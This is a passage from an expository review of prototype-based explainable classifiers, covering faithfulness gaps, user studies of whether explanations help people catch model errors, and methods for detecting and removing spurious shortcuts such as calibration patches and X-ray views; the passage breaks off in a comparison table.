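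Absence is also hard to display because there is no matching region to box. ProtoPNet's negative weights count matches to other classes rather than absences, but they also affect the result and are missing from an explanation that shows only evidence for the winning class. NP-ProtoPNet, which its designers demonstrated on chest X-rays for Covid-19, deliberately treats positive and negative evidence as equally important. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) warns that such a network may choose class D mainly because it is very confident that the image doesn't look like A, B or C. Showing only the closest match to D would then leave out most of the reason for the answer.

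### When the displayed text is not the prototype

Prototype networks for text can also leave out the weights, and they can show the wrong example. *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) examines three such designs: proto-lm, ProtoTEx and ProtoPatient. Each uses a language model to turn a text into a vector and compares that vector with learned prototypes.

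The explanations differ from the models' computation in two ways. First, proto-lm and ProtoTEx choose which prototypes to show only by their closeness to the input, although the models' outputs also depend on class weights. Second, a prototype in all three designs is a vector with no text of its own, so the explanation shows the training text whose vector is nearest. The network never uses that text's vector when it classifies. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and the vector of its displayed text in proto-lm and ProtoTEx on two datasets, and it was never zero.

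An earlier evaluation had found proto-lm's explanations faithful. It removed prototypes, or kept only some of them, and measured how the prediction changed, much as Davoodi and colleagues did. This tests the stored vectors but not the displayed texts, so the result would have been the same whatever texts the explanation showed.

The repair, Faithful Alignment, has two parts. The first ranks prototypes by similarity multiplied by the weight for the predicted class and removes negative weights. The second applies ProtoPNet's projection step to training texts.

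Average accuracy rose by 0.72 points for proto-lm and 0.64 for ProtoPatient, but fell by 2.94 for ProtoTEx. Some of the losses behind these averages were large, although Koulogeorge and colleagues describe the losses as minor. ProtoTEx with the language model BART fell from 77.6% to 63.1% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With the language models ELECTRA and Llama 2, ProtoTEx lost no more than 3.5 points on any task.

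They suspect that ProtoTEx suffers because its prototypes don't belong to particular classes, so projection may move one onto a text from the wrong class. Their description of the method suggests another possible cause. ProtoTEx multiplies its weights by raw distances, which grow as texts become less alike, so a negative weight means that closeness counts in favour of a class, as in Li and colleagues' digit network. If the repair removes negative weights without first converting distances into similarities, closeness can no longer count in favour of any class, and the ranking will tend to put distant prototypes first. An auditor has to know whether a network multiplies its weights by distances or similarities before interpreting their signs.

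Koulogeorge and colleagues did not test image networks because they knew of none with these faults. But the misclassified crow shows that ranking by similarity can mislead in image networks too, and image networks without projection also display examples that differ from their prototypes.

### Redundant prototypes and equally accurate models

Even a complete and correctly ranked list of prototypes can make an important feature seem unimportant if several prototypes measure the same thing, like the six near-identical wing patterns in Lin and Wright's example. If each of the six adds 2 points to a class's score, removing one lowers the score by only 2, although the wing contributes 12. An auditor should therefore remove similar prototypes together.

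Redundancy also helps to explain why many sets of weights can be about equally accurate. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, calculate such sets for a ProtoPNet. They fix the encoder and the prototypes and vary only the class weights w. Near the best weights w*, the training loss, which measures the network's errors, is approximately

loss(w) = loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

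where the matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. All weights whose loss stays under a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball around w*. If two prototypes for a class have nearly the same scores on every image, raising one weight and lowering the other barely changes the total, so the ellipsoid is long in that direction.

Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which corresponds to cutting the ellipsoid with a plane. Any point on the cut is a model that does almost as well without the prototype. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, every model in the set needs that prototype. Across three datasets and six encoders, Donnelly and colleagues computed the set from a trained network in under 20 minutes and could remove up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes without lowering test accuracy.

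In one bird model, removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight of prototype 415, although the two were fairly different. The weights describe both the original and the changed model correctly, but the explanations differ. A large weight is therefore evidence about one model and doesn't show that the task requires the feature. If an auditor has a suspicious prototype removed, the new model needs its own audit, because it may use the same shortcut through another prototype. Donnelly and colleagues don't vary the encoder or the prototypes, so the full range of equally accurate models is wider than the range they study.

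Donnelly and colleagues also tried the method on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven categories. Of its 21 prototypes, ten either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of these raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The tenth looked just as dispensable, but no model in the set could do without it. When they removed all ten, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The network depended on whatever the tenth prototype measured, but it was impossible to tell from the picture whether that was a shortcut or a real sign of disease.

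## What user studies found

Someone can work through a network's scores and weights and still not understand an explanation, so researchers have also studied how people respond to explanations. Some studies ask people whether an explanation seems good. Others test whether people can use it to work out the model's answer or tell when that answer is wrong. Only the second kind matters for an audit, because people may like an explanation that doesn't help them predict the model's answer or spot its errors.

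In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. On average, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. The studies compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with GradCAM and BagNet, two methods that explain a prediction by a heatmap alone. GradCAM colours the parts of an image that contributed to an ordinary network's score for a class. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image, so its heatmap shows how much each region contributed.

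### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In one task, each participant saw ten photographs, along with the network's prediction and an explanation for each. Five predictions were right and five were wrong, and participants had to say which ones they believed. For the prototype networks, the photographs showed birds, and numbers replaced the species names so that knowledge of birds would not help.

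Participants who were shown explanations believed more than half of the wrong predictions with all four methods. The rate was lowest for ProtoPNet, at 53.6%, and was 62.8% for ProtoTree. On the same kind of photographs, it was 57.6% for BagNet and 67.2% for GradCAM.

Participants judged ProtoPNet's predictions correctly about 60% of the time, counting right and wrong predictions together, where guessing would give 50%. They must therefore have believed roughly 74% of its right predictions. At these rates, one person's approval of an explanation is weak evidence that the prediction is right. For a network that is right about 80% of the time, as this ProtoPNet was, approval raises the chance that the prediction is right from 80% to about 85%. Rejection lowers it to about 70%, so even a rejected prediction is still much more likely to be right than wrong.

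The participants seem to have understood the task. They rated each prototype's similarity to its matched region from 1 to 4, averaging 2.9 when they believed ProtoPNet's prediction and 2.0 when they did not. For ProtoTree, Kim and colleagues first taught participants to follow a small decision tree for fruit, and the participants answered 86.5% of the questions about it correctly. They probably failed to spot errors because a network tends to confuse species that look alike, so a prototype from the wrong species can still match the image convincingly.

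Kim and colleagues also tested whether examples help by adding three photographs of the predicted class to each heatmap in a second version of the task. The table gives the percentage of predictions that participants believed, first without the examples and then with them, calculated from the supplementary material for *HIVE*.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
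|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4 → 83.2 | 67.2 → 63.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6 → 83.6 | 57.6 → 55.6 |
| GradCAM, everyday objects | 70.8 → 78.4 | 55.2 → 56.4 |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0 → 77.2 | 64.4 → 57.2 |

The examples raised belief in correct predictions by 8 to 11 points. Belief in wrong predictions fell by 3 points on average. With 50 people per version, any of the four changes could easily be due to chance. The examples therefore mostly made people more willing to accept correct answers, which helps someone who relies on the model much more than someone looking for its mistakes. These examples were whole photographs that played no part in the prediction, so the result may not apply to prototypes that the network uses.

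### Working out the network's answer

In another task, Kim and colleagues showed participants a photograph with explanations for four classes and asked which class was correct. The ProtoPNet version used the four species with the highest totals, and only photographs that the network had classified correctly. It therefore tests whether people can identify the network's answer from the explanations, but it can't show whether they would notice a mistake.

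Participants chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. ProtoTree's full tree had 511 nodes, which overwhelmed even the researchers' own testers, so participants made only the last two decisions on the path, each time judging whether a prototype was present in the photograph. If the two judgments were equally hard, participants got each one right about 58% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

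GradCAM reached 71.2% on birds, but the comparison with ProtoPNet isn't even. Kim and colleagues scaled the colours of GradCAM's four heatmaps together, so the class with the strongest evidence could have the most intense map, and a participant could do well by choosing it. For ProtoPNet, they removed the scores, weights and heatmaps and shuffled the order of the matches, so participants could judge only from the pictures.

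An early version of the study showed participants photographs of everyday objects, half of which the network had misclassified, and asked separately for the correct class and the network's answer. With BagNet, participants identified the network's answer 56.0% of the time and the correct class 42.0% of the time. An explanation can thus help people see what a model decided more than it helps them see whether the model was right.

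Davoodi and colleagues object to several parts of this design. It covers only two prototype networks and one dataset, of bird species that participants can't be expected to tell apart. Participants may interpret the points on a rating scale differently. ProtoPNet's rectangles can include parts of the bird that the heatmap does not mark. The network also compares all its prototypes and uses their scores, whereas participants saw the matches sorted by species and without scores.

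The objections about rectangles and rating scales are fair. Hiding the scores is easier to defend. It makes the task less like the network's computation, but it isolates what people learn from the pictures, which distinguish a prototype explanation from a table of numbers.

Davoodi and colleagues ran experiments on Mechanical Turk using photographs of birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and related wild animals. Participants had to complete a short qualifying test without a mistake, and hidden check questions screened out careless answers. In one experiment, participants judged whether a single prototype marked a relevant part of its subject. In a second, they judged whether a prototype and the region it matched showed the same thing. In a third, they tried to work out which class the network had chosen. The table gives the results in per cent, including those for SPARROW, which trains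 prototypes to be distinct and narrow in scope, and Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes have pieces that can shift position.

| Design | Prototypes that people accepted | Matches that people found alike | Network's answers that people guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
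| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

People predicted ProtoPNet's answers 96.0% of the time, even though they judged only 40.4% of its matches to be similar. The format of the test explains most of this difference. Participants saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes for a photograph, each with its class number and a "confidence", which was its score as a percentage of the highest score. According to the instructions, the AI would choose a class based on how similar and how frequent the prototypes were.

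Suppose seven of the ten prototypes belong to species 45 and three to species 12, each with a confidence between 70% and 100%. The seven add up to at least 490% and the three to at most 300%, so species 45 has the higher total. A participant could work this out without looking at the photographs. This method was even more reliable because the test excluded photographs for which the top ten prototypes didn't determine the answer.

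ProtoPool's low score supports this reading. Each of its shared prototypes had three class numbers, so counting them often gives no clear winner. A control group that saw the numbers without the pictures would settle the question, but the experiment had none. The 96.0% is good evidence that people can follow the final sum once they have the scores and labels, but it doesn't show that the pictures add anything.

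Sinhamahapatra and colleagues showed 15 people the prototypes of a class and asked them to pick the class from ten options, such as toaster, mosque and snowmobile. People were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, whose prototypes don't belong to particular classes. ProtoPNet's figure is high because each of its prototypes is a patch from a photograph of the class, and someone who sees a snowmobile's skis can name the class regardless of what the network measured in that patch. When the same people judged the prototypes one by one, only 27% of ProtoPNet's and 20% of ProtoTree's counted as fully useful for identifying the class.

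### Whether people see the likeness

Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments had shown that a network's similarity scores can differ from the similarities people see. Kim and colleagues tried to measure this difference by comparing participants' similarity ratings with the networks' scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. This may be partly because ProtoTree's scores vary so little. In two decision paths that Sinhamahapatra and colleagues show, every prototype the network detected has a score of at least 0.967. If most scores are that close to 1, they can't follow people's ratings closely.

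ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable across photographs, so Kim and colleagues used the order of the matches instead. The rank correlation between this order and people's average ratings was -0.52 (p = 0.12) when people judged predictions and -0.25 (p = 0.49) when they chose among four species. The researchers take this as evidence that the network's measure of similarity differs from people's judgments.

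In *HIVE*, a correlation of -0.52 probably means that people tended to agree with the network's order. The supplementary material doesn't say how to read the sign, but it reports "no significant negative correlation" and concludes that there is a gap, which makes sense only if a negative value would have meant agreement. It would mean agreement if rank 1 is the network's best match, because better matches would then have lower rank numbers and higher ratings.

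The p-values also reveal how little data the test had. For n points and a correlation r, the usual test computes

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

The correlations r = -0.52 (p = 0.12) and r = -0.25 (p = 0.49) are both consistent with n = 10, so each test seems to have compared ten ranks, one for each of the ten prototypes in a class. With so few points, a correlation must lie beyond about ±0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval around -0.52 runs from roughly -0.87 to 0.16, so the data are compatible with both strong agreement and none. The test was too small to show that ProtoPNet's similarity is unrelated to people's. Even a strong correlation would not have shown that individual matches look right, because each of the ten points averages many ratings.

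The similarity experiment by Davoodi and colleagues is better evidence. Raters compared 1,984 pairs of matches and chose the match whose two regions were conceptually closer, or answered "Both" or "None". They found only 43.0% of matches alike for TesNet, the best design. Unimportant matches can't explain these poor results, because the researchers used the prototypes that mattered most to each classification. These photographs were also unaltered, unlike the ones in Hoffmann and colleagues' attack.

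The exact percentages are less certain than the overall result. A rater who found both matches good might have chosen only the better one. There is also no human benchmark. Even if an ornithologist had picked pairs of patches showing the same body part, raters might not have found all of them alike.

Davoodi and colleagues also noticed that a prototype and the image region it matches can look very different when a network has few prototypes. A TesNet with one prototype for each of the seven animal groups reached about 88% accuracy, although its prototypes hardly resembled the regions they matched. The network only compares scores, so a photograph of a fox gets the right label if it is closer to the fox prototype than to the other six, even if it is not very close to any of them. Explaining that label as "this looks like that" would be misleading, because the photograph only resembles the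 fox prototype more than it resembles the others.

People seem to grasp the likeness more easily when they see more examples. In a user study in *This Looks Like Those*, people who saw several patches for each prototype were 62.1% accurate, while those who saw ProtoPNet's single patches were 51.5% accurate, which was not reliably better than guessing. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but even the people who saw several patches made many mistakes.

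### What people approve of

In Davoodi and colleagues' study, the question about single prototypes measures whether people approve of them. Raters imagined someone pointing to the marked region and saying that the picture shows a bird because of this part. A region counted as good if it contained only identifying parts of the subject. By this standard, raters accepted 95.2% of TesNet's prototypes and 65.5% of ProtoPNet's.

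An auditor should be careful with a ranking based on raters' approval. Raters would reject a prototype that accurately showed a shortcut, much as a radiologist would reject a box around the letter stamped on an X-ray. A low approval rate can mean that the prototypes are confusing or that they accurately show the network's bad reasons. The experiment can't tell which, because it doesn't test what the network's scores depended on.

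*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) reports the user study with the most relevant participants so far. The study used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. ProtoSSL first learns prototypes from unlabelled recordings, then assigns them to diagnoses. After that, it projects each prototype onto a real recording or a segment of one, as ProtoPNet does. The study compared ProtoSSL with a network that learned its prototypes from labelled recordings, which is the usual method.

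Seven final-year medical students with formal training in reading ECGs reviewed 20 cases covering four diagnoses, without knowing which network produced each explanation. They judged 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes to be good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% for the rival network. They found 82.9% of ProtoSSL's matches convincing, compared with 67.9% for the rival. Both differences have a p-value of 0.0156, the lowest this test can give with seven people. This is the chance that all seven would favor the same network if neither were better, 2 × (1/2)⁷, so every student rated ProtoSSL higher on both questions.

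Participants preferred the less accurate network, which scored 0.881 against the other's 0.900. The score is the chance that a recording with a given diagnosis ranks above one without it, averaged over 71 labels. Song and colleagues conclude that the patterns most useful for classification aren't always the ones people recognise as clear examples. This is plausible, and it is another reason not to treat people's approval of a network as a measure of how well it works.

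Song and colleagues used only cases that both networks had diagnosed correctly. This keeps differences in accuracy from affecting the ratings, but it also means the study did not test whether the explanations help people catch errors. Testing that would have required the students to rate explanations of wrong diagnoses as well. If they had found 82.9% of those convincing too, their ratings would not have helped identify wrong diagnoses. If they had found only 20% convincing, a doctor could use an unconvincing match as a reason to check the diagnosis.

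Kim and colleagues' participants also valued explanations more than their results justified. To give up explanations, they wanted a model that was, on average, 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, such as identifying birds for education, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one, such as driving. One participant said that without reasons "there's no way for me to question or check its progress". Yet in the main task, participants accepted most of the wrong predictions they could have questioned. After learning their scores, they lowered their rating of their own understanding from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5.

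### What happens when people make the decision

In most real uses, a person looks at a case, receives the model's suggestion and then decides. Whether an explanation helps depends on how often the person is right with the model's help, compared with either alone, and on which suggestions the person follows. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the share of the model's wrong decisions that people adopt.

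Kim and colleagues measured the share of wrong predictions that participants believed, which comes close to this definition. But the participants had no answers of their own to give up, because the bird species were identified by number. Also, only a small reward depended on their choices. None of the prototype studies described here measured the combined accuracy of person and model. Recent trials with other kinds of explanation show why that measurement is needed.

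*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared written explanations, bar charts, highlighted text and no explanation. With written explanations, people who had no experience with AI switched to the AI's suggestion 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the explanations persuaded them but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. People with experience were more selective, switching 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. With bar charts, however, experienced people switched more often when the AI was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%).

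*AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied decisions about tutoring students. Novices followed the AI more than experts did, which raised their overall accuracy but also led them to accept more of its errors. In most conditions, people with the AI's help were less accurate than the AI alone, which was right about 80% of the time. Explanations that combined written reasons with highlighting improved people's decisions only modestly, and people took longer with the AI's help. In *From Text to Trust*, people predicted incomes and whether offenders would be arrested again. Analyses written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the AI.

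Examples might work better than text or charts, since a person can inspect a picture and disagree with it. The results for heatmaps with added photographs give this idea limited support, because the photographs increased belief in correct predictions more than they changed belief in wrong ones. A trial of prototypes would need to include cases where the model is wrong, record people's own answers first, and compare the explanation with a plain statement of the model's answer and confidence. Without that last comparison, a benefit that came from the model's accuracy or stated confidence could be wrongly attributed to the prototypes.

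It is also unclear how far these results apply to auditors. The prototype studies relied mostly on paid online workers, and none describes its participants as model auditors. Trained auditors might do better, and the difference between novices and people with AI experience suggests that knowledge of AI can make people more selective. The medical students knew their subject, but their task contained no errors for them to find.

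Auditors also work under different conditions from study participants. With a labelled set of test images, they already know which predictions are wrong, so they don't have to guess this from an explanation. They can read the scores and weights that Kim and colleagues hid, look at hundreds of cases, and erase a region to see whether the score changes. They usually need to work out why the model fails, or whether it is right for a bad reason. A study can test directly whether explanations help with this by giving people a network with a known fault and recording whether the explanations lead them to it.

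## Do prototypes help people find faults in a model?

Researchers can test whether prototypes reveal a fault by planting a shortcut in the training data or choosing a dataset that already contains one. For example, they can paste a hospital's tag onto the X-rays of one age group. The test also has to include networks without faults, because otherwise a participant could catch every fault just by calling every network faulty.

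### How to test for a known shortcut

A network can see a tag throughout training and still not rely on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore measure the reliance with a "spurious score". They take images that lack the tag and that the network does not assign to the tagged class, add the tag, and count how many change to that class:

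spurious score = images that change to the tagged class / images that received the tag

They call a network faulty if its score is above 0.85, and sound if its score is below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut tested. Besides the tag, they planted a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Their images were X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs.

Suppose a faulty network relies on a tag that appears in some images. If its explanations mark the tag on those images, they can help someone confirm an existing suspicion. They can alert someone who suspects nothing only if they also look different from a sound network's explanations on images without the tag. An explanation that marks the tag when the network ignores it raises a false alarm.

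Heatmaps raised many false alarms. On the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues compared four kinds of heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty network but still 0.46 to 0.61 for the sound one. Someone who saw a highlighted tag could not safely conclude that the network relied on it.

### Skin patches and emergency-room X-rays

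The most favourable results for prototypes come from medicine. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained PIP-Net on photographs of skin lesions. Coloured calibration patches appear in half of the images of benign lesions and in none of the images of malignant ones. The network's test accuracy of 94.1% did not indicate a problem, but 43 of its prototypes matched the patches. When the researchers pasted patches into images of malignant lesions, the share that the network recognised as malignant fell from 67.0% to 9.1%.

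They then set the class weights of these prototypes to zero, without retraining the network. It now recognised 65.7% of the malignant lesions with pasted patches, compared with 69.3% without them, and its overall accuracy fell only to 93.5%. If we assume that adding a patch never changes a "benign" answer to "malignant", we can roughly estimate the spurious score from these figures. It was about 0.86 before the correction ((67.0 − 9.1) / 67.0) and about 0.05 afterwards ((69.3 − 65.7) / 69.3). By Adebayo and colleagues' limits, the network was faulty before the correction and sound afterwards.

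But Nauta and colleagues already knew about the patches and used existing outlines of them to find the 43 prototypes. The experiment therefore shows that the prototypes contained the shortcut and that the network used it, but not that someone with no suspicion would have spotted it. Still, only 119 prototypes were in use, so a person could look through them all.

The researchers' hip X-ray results are better evidence that prototypes help people discover faults. When they looked at the 42 prototypes that counted towards a fracture, they noticed that 20 responded only to one type of X-ray view. Hospital staff take this view in the emergency room when a patient can't move, and immobile patients often have a broken hip. After the researchers disabled the 20 prototypes, roughly half of the images with this view scored zero for both classes, which showed that the network had relied on the view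 alone for those images.

The prototypes also exposed errors in the data. Some hip X-rays had text in the upper-right corner. One ankle prototype matched casts and splints, which appear in follow-up X-rays that the dataset should have excluded. In a third set of X-rays, a prototype for metal implants drew attention to an image labelled normal that contained metal.

Other prototypes were harder to judge. The most important prototype for hip fractures always matched the joint, although the fracture often lay slightly below it. Nauta and colleagues suggest that this prototype may respond to arthritis and bone loss, which are plausible signs of risk, but they did not test this. Several ankle prototypes matched soft tissue with no apparent medical relevance. An auditor can see that such a prototype looks odd but needs an experiment to find out whether the model is using a shortcut.

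### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess a classifier of dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some of them learned which shortcuts the model might be using. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for three kinds of explanation and for a control group that saw only the model's predictions.

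| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the concept scores led people to reject the faulty model, and only when people had been warned. These scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names and illustrates with examples, so the user has to think of the shortcut first.

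The training examples are closest to prototypes. They were the ones that had most affected each prediction, according to a method called influence functions. People who saw them gave the faulty model a 3 instead of a 4, but they also gave the sound model a 3. The examples made people more doubtful in general and didn't help them tell the two models apart.

Influence functions need an input to explain, which is part of the difficulty. If the input has no tag, the influential examples give little sign that the model relies on tags, so Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing an input that contains the suspected shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tests a newer method that also highlights regions within the influential training images. The researchers put a coloured square into some training photographs of dogs, then explained the model's answers for ships with the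 same square. As they marked more of the dogs, the model got more of the marked ships wrong. But an auditor who didn't know about the square would have no marked ships to start from.

Prototype networks avoid this difficulty because their prototypes are the same for every input. An auditor can review them all without choosing a test image, and the prototypes come from the training data, which contains the shortcut. Nauta and colleagues found the emergency-room view this way. Adebayo and colleagues did not test prototype networks, so their results don't show that prototypes would fail too.

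People can also miss information that an explanation contains. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human examiner with a classifier trained to distinguish the explanations of faulty networks from those of sound ones. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple computer-drawn images, and kept 30 of each for the final test. The classifier identified the faulty networks from influential training examples with 88.7% accuracy when the shortcut was a small square and 79.5% when it was faint noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing.

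Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain evidence of a shortcut that people can't see. However, their classifier had learned from 140 labelled networks, half of which had that shortcut. An auditor who has only one network and doesn't suspect a shortcut has no such labelled examples to learn from. The result still suggests checking which training images an explanation selects, as well as what they show. An auditor with records of where each image came from could easily check whether the examples for one diagnosis come mostly from one scanner.

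### When people expect the shortcut

In a user study with a prototype network, Donnelly and colleagues tested whether people can pick out bad prototypes when they know what to look for. They added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species, and left the photographs of the other 100 species unchanged. They then asked 31 people recruited online to remove, as quickly as possible, every prototype that focused entirely on one of the squares.

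The participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average, with a standard deviation of 44.6. They all examined the same network with the same instructions, so a spread this large means that some people missed many bad prototypes, others removed many good ones, or both. The instruction to work fast probably contributed to these errors, but people disagreed widely even about a coloured square that they knew to expect.

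A stricter experiment would give people several prototype networks, some faulty and some sound, without describing the fault. None of the studies here did this. The favourable cases come from researchers examining datasets they knew well. Where people failed to find faults when they had not been warned, they were using other kinds of explanation.

### Finding prototypes in an existing network

Most networks in use have no prototypes, and an auditor usually can't ask for a redesign. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, extract prototypes from ordinary networks after training. Their method, PCX, works in four steps:

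1. For each training image of a class, calculate how much each neuron in a chosen layer contributed to the class score. Each neuron stands for a concept, such as feathers or water.
2. Group the resulting lists of contributions into clusters, each modelled as a Gaussian distribution with its own centre and spread.
3. Treat the centre of each cluster as a prototype, and illustrate it with the nearest training image.
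4. For a new image, calculate how likely its contributions are under the clusters of the predicted class. A low likelihood marks the prediction as unusual.

A prototype here represents a typical way of reaching an answer, and the network never compares anything with it. The explanation is therefore a separate model of the kind Rudin distrusts, although it can still reveal real faults. Subtracting the prototype from the new image's contributions also shows what is unusual. If the typical flamingo gets 5 points from red and 2 from water, and a new one gets 2 from red and 5 from water, the differences are −3 and +3, so the network relied less on the bird's colour and more on its surroundings than usual.

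Dreyer and colleagues found several shortcuts in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The main concept for the class "carton" was a grey Chinese watermark that covers the whole image. Another group of carton images showed cats in boxes, and the network counted cat features as evidence for a carton. Some prototypes of wolves and lynxes included fences. Many training images of ties had low resolution, so the network associated blur with the class "Windsor tie".

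Flagging unusual predictions would not have exposed the watermark, because watermarks are typical of cartons in the training data. Blur was likewise typical of ties, so the method treated a blurred image from an unrelated collection as an ordinary tie. Dreyer and colleagues noticed the fault only when they asked why the method had treated the image as ordinary. An auditor therefore has to inspect the prototypes rather than rely only on warnings.

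The warnings work well for images unrelated to the task. For networks trained on birds, PCX scored an average of 98.0 at separating bird photographs from unrelated images, compared with 92.0 for a standard method based on the network's confidence. The score is the percentage chance that the method rates an unrelated image as more unusual than a bird photograph. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, an existing method did slightly better than PCX. Separating closely related animals was harder, with scores of 71 to 83 depending on the network.

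Nobody planted these shortcuts, so there is no way to tell how many PCX missed. A short list of prototypes can also leave out a shortcut that affects a minority of images. The cats in cartons, for example, got their own prototype only when Dreyer and colleagues increased the number per class.

### Which shortcuts a prototype can show

A part-prototype network is best at revealing reliance on a separate, visible object, such as a tag, a ruler or a coloured patch. The object has its own place in the image, so a prototype can match it alone. A viewer who sees a row of coloured patches among the reasons for "benign" needs little training to recognise the fault.

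A shortcut based on the type of image is harder to notice. The emergency-room prototypes showed ordinary pieces of an X-ray, and the edge of the bed was visible in only some of the images. To recognise the problem, a person had to notice that the matches all came from the same view and know why doctors take it. Someone who saw only the cropped patches might have missed it.

Blur, contrast and overall tone affect the whole image, so a part-prototype picture hides them, as it hid the JPEG artefacts in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment. Dreyer and colleagues found the watermark and the blur because their method separates a prediction into concepts and shows several images for each. This makes it easier to notice a property the images share across their whole area, if it is visible. Dreyer and colleagues note that the watermark is hard to see in print.

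A prototype image also can't show that an object is missing. None of the malignant lesions in the skin dataset had a coloured patch, so a network could learn to treat the lack of a patch as a sign of cancer, but the prototype for this would show plain skin. A network that gives absence its own weight, like the one Saralajew and colleagues built, could list the missing patch as evidence, but only if it also had a prototype for the patch.

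Faults that involve a combination of features are hard to find for another reason. ProtoPNet's last layer only adds up scores, so it can't express a rule such as "the tag counts only if the lung looks dark". If the network learns such a rule, the encoder has to apply it before the network compares the image with its prototypes, and large receptive fields make this possible. A single score then depends on both the tag and the lung, but the box drawn on the image marks only one place.

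One prototype may respond to several things. PIP-Net's prototype for casts and splints also responded to soft tissue in a few images. *This looks like what?* warns that mixed prototypes make it hard for people to correct the model, since removing one may also remove legitimate evidence. It adds that a rectangular patch often contains several objects, which makes it easy for viewers to see the reason they already expected.

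### Does removing the prototype remove the behaviour?

For the skin lesions, setting the weights to zero removed nearly all of the effect. The network could still use its other prototypes for benign lesions, and because it was not retrained, it could not relearn the shortcut.

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, designed their method, ProtoPDebug, to prevent this. For each prototype, a person looks at the five or ten training images that match it best and marks any match that looks like a shortcut. The software cuts out the marked region and adds its encoding to a list of forbidden concepts. It then retrains the network with a penalty:

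penalty = average over classes of the highest similarity between any prototype of the class and any concept forbidden for it

A second term rewards prototypes for staying close to regions that the person approved. The cycle repeats until the person finds no more shortcuts.

In a first test with five bird species, the researchers added coloured squares to the training photographs of three species. With one marked example per square, ProtoPDebug performed as well as a network trained on clean photographs. An earlier method, which penalises prototypes for matching irrelevant pixels, did not perform as well even with outlines for every training image. But ProtoPDebug sometimes learned to use water as a new shortcut.

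The same thing happened with five bird species that Bontempelli and colleagues chose because natural backgrounds misled the network. In the first round, its prototypes showed branches and sky. After they forbade the branches for one species, its next prototype showed a chain. They accepted all the prototypes after two rounds of correction. The average F1 score, which combines how many birds of a species the network finds with how often it is right when it names that species, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. The share of prototype activation that fell on the bird rose from 68% to 88%. Both this share and the forbidden cut-outs come from enlarged heatmaps, so a misplaced heatmap could make the correction look better than it is or stop the network from using the wrong feature.

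On chest X-rays, four rounds of debugging raised the F1 score for detecting Covid-19 from 0.26 to 0.54. The test images came from different collections than the training images, so the gain suggests that the network relied less on quirks of its training data. The network was still a poor detector, since the test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative images, and calling every image positive would give an F1 score of 0.51 for the positive class. If the reported score is an average over both classes, tossing a coin would give about 0.49.

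Donnelly and colleagues compared four ways to remove the prototypes that their 31 participants had rejected. Their own method, Proto-RSet, searches among class weights that give nearly equal accuracy for a model that doesn't use those prototypes. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in accuracy on validation images, and the computing time.

| Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Minutes | Do removed prototypes stay out? |
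|---|---|---|---|
| Set weights to zero | −6.4 ± 2.9 | 0 | Yes |
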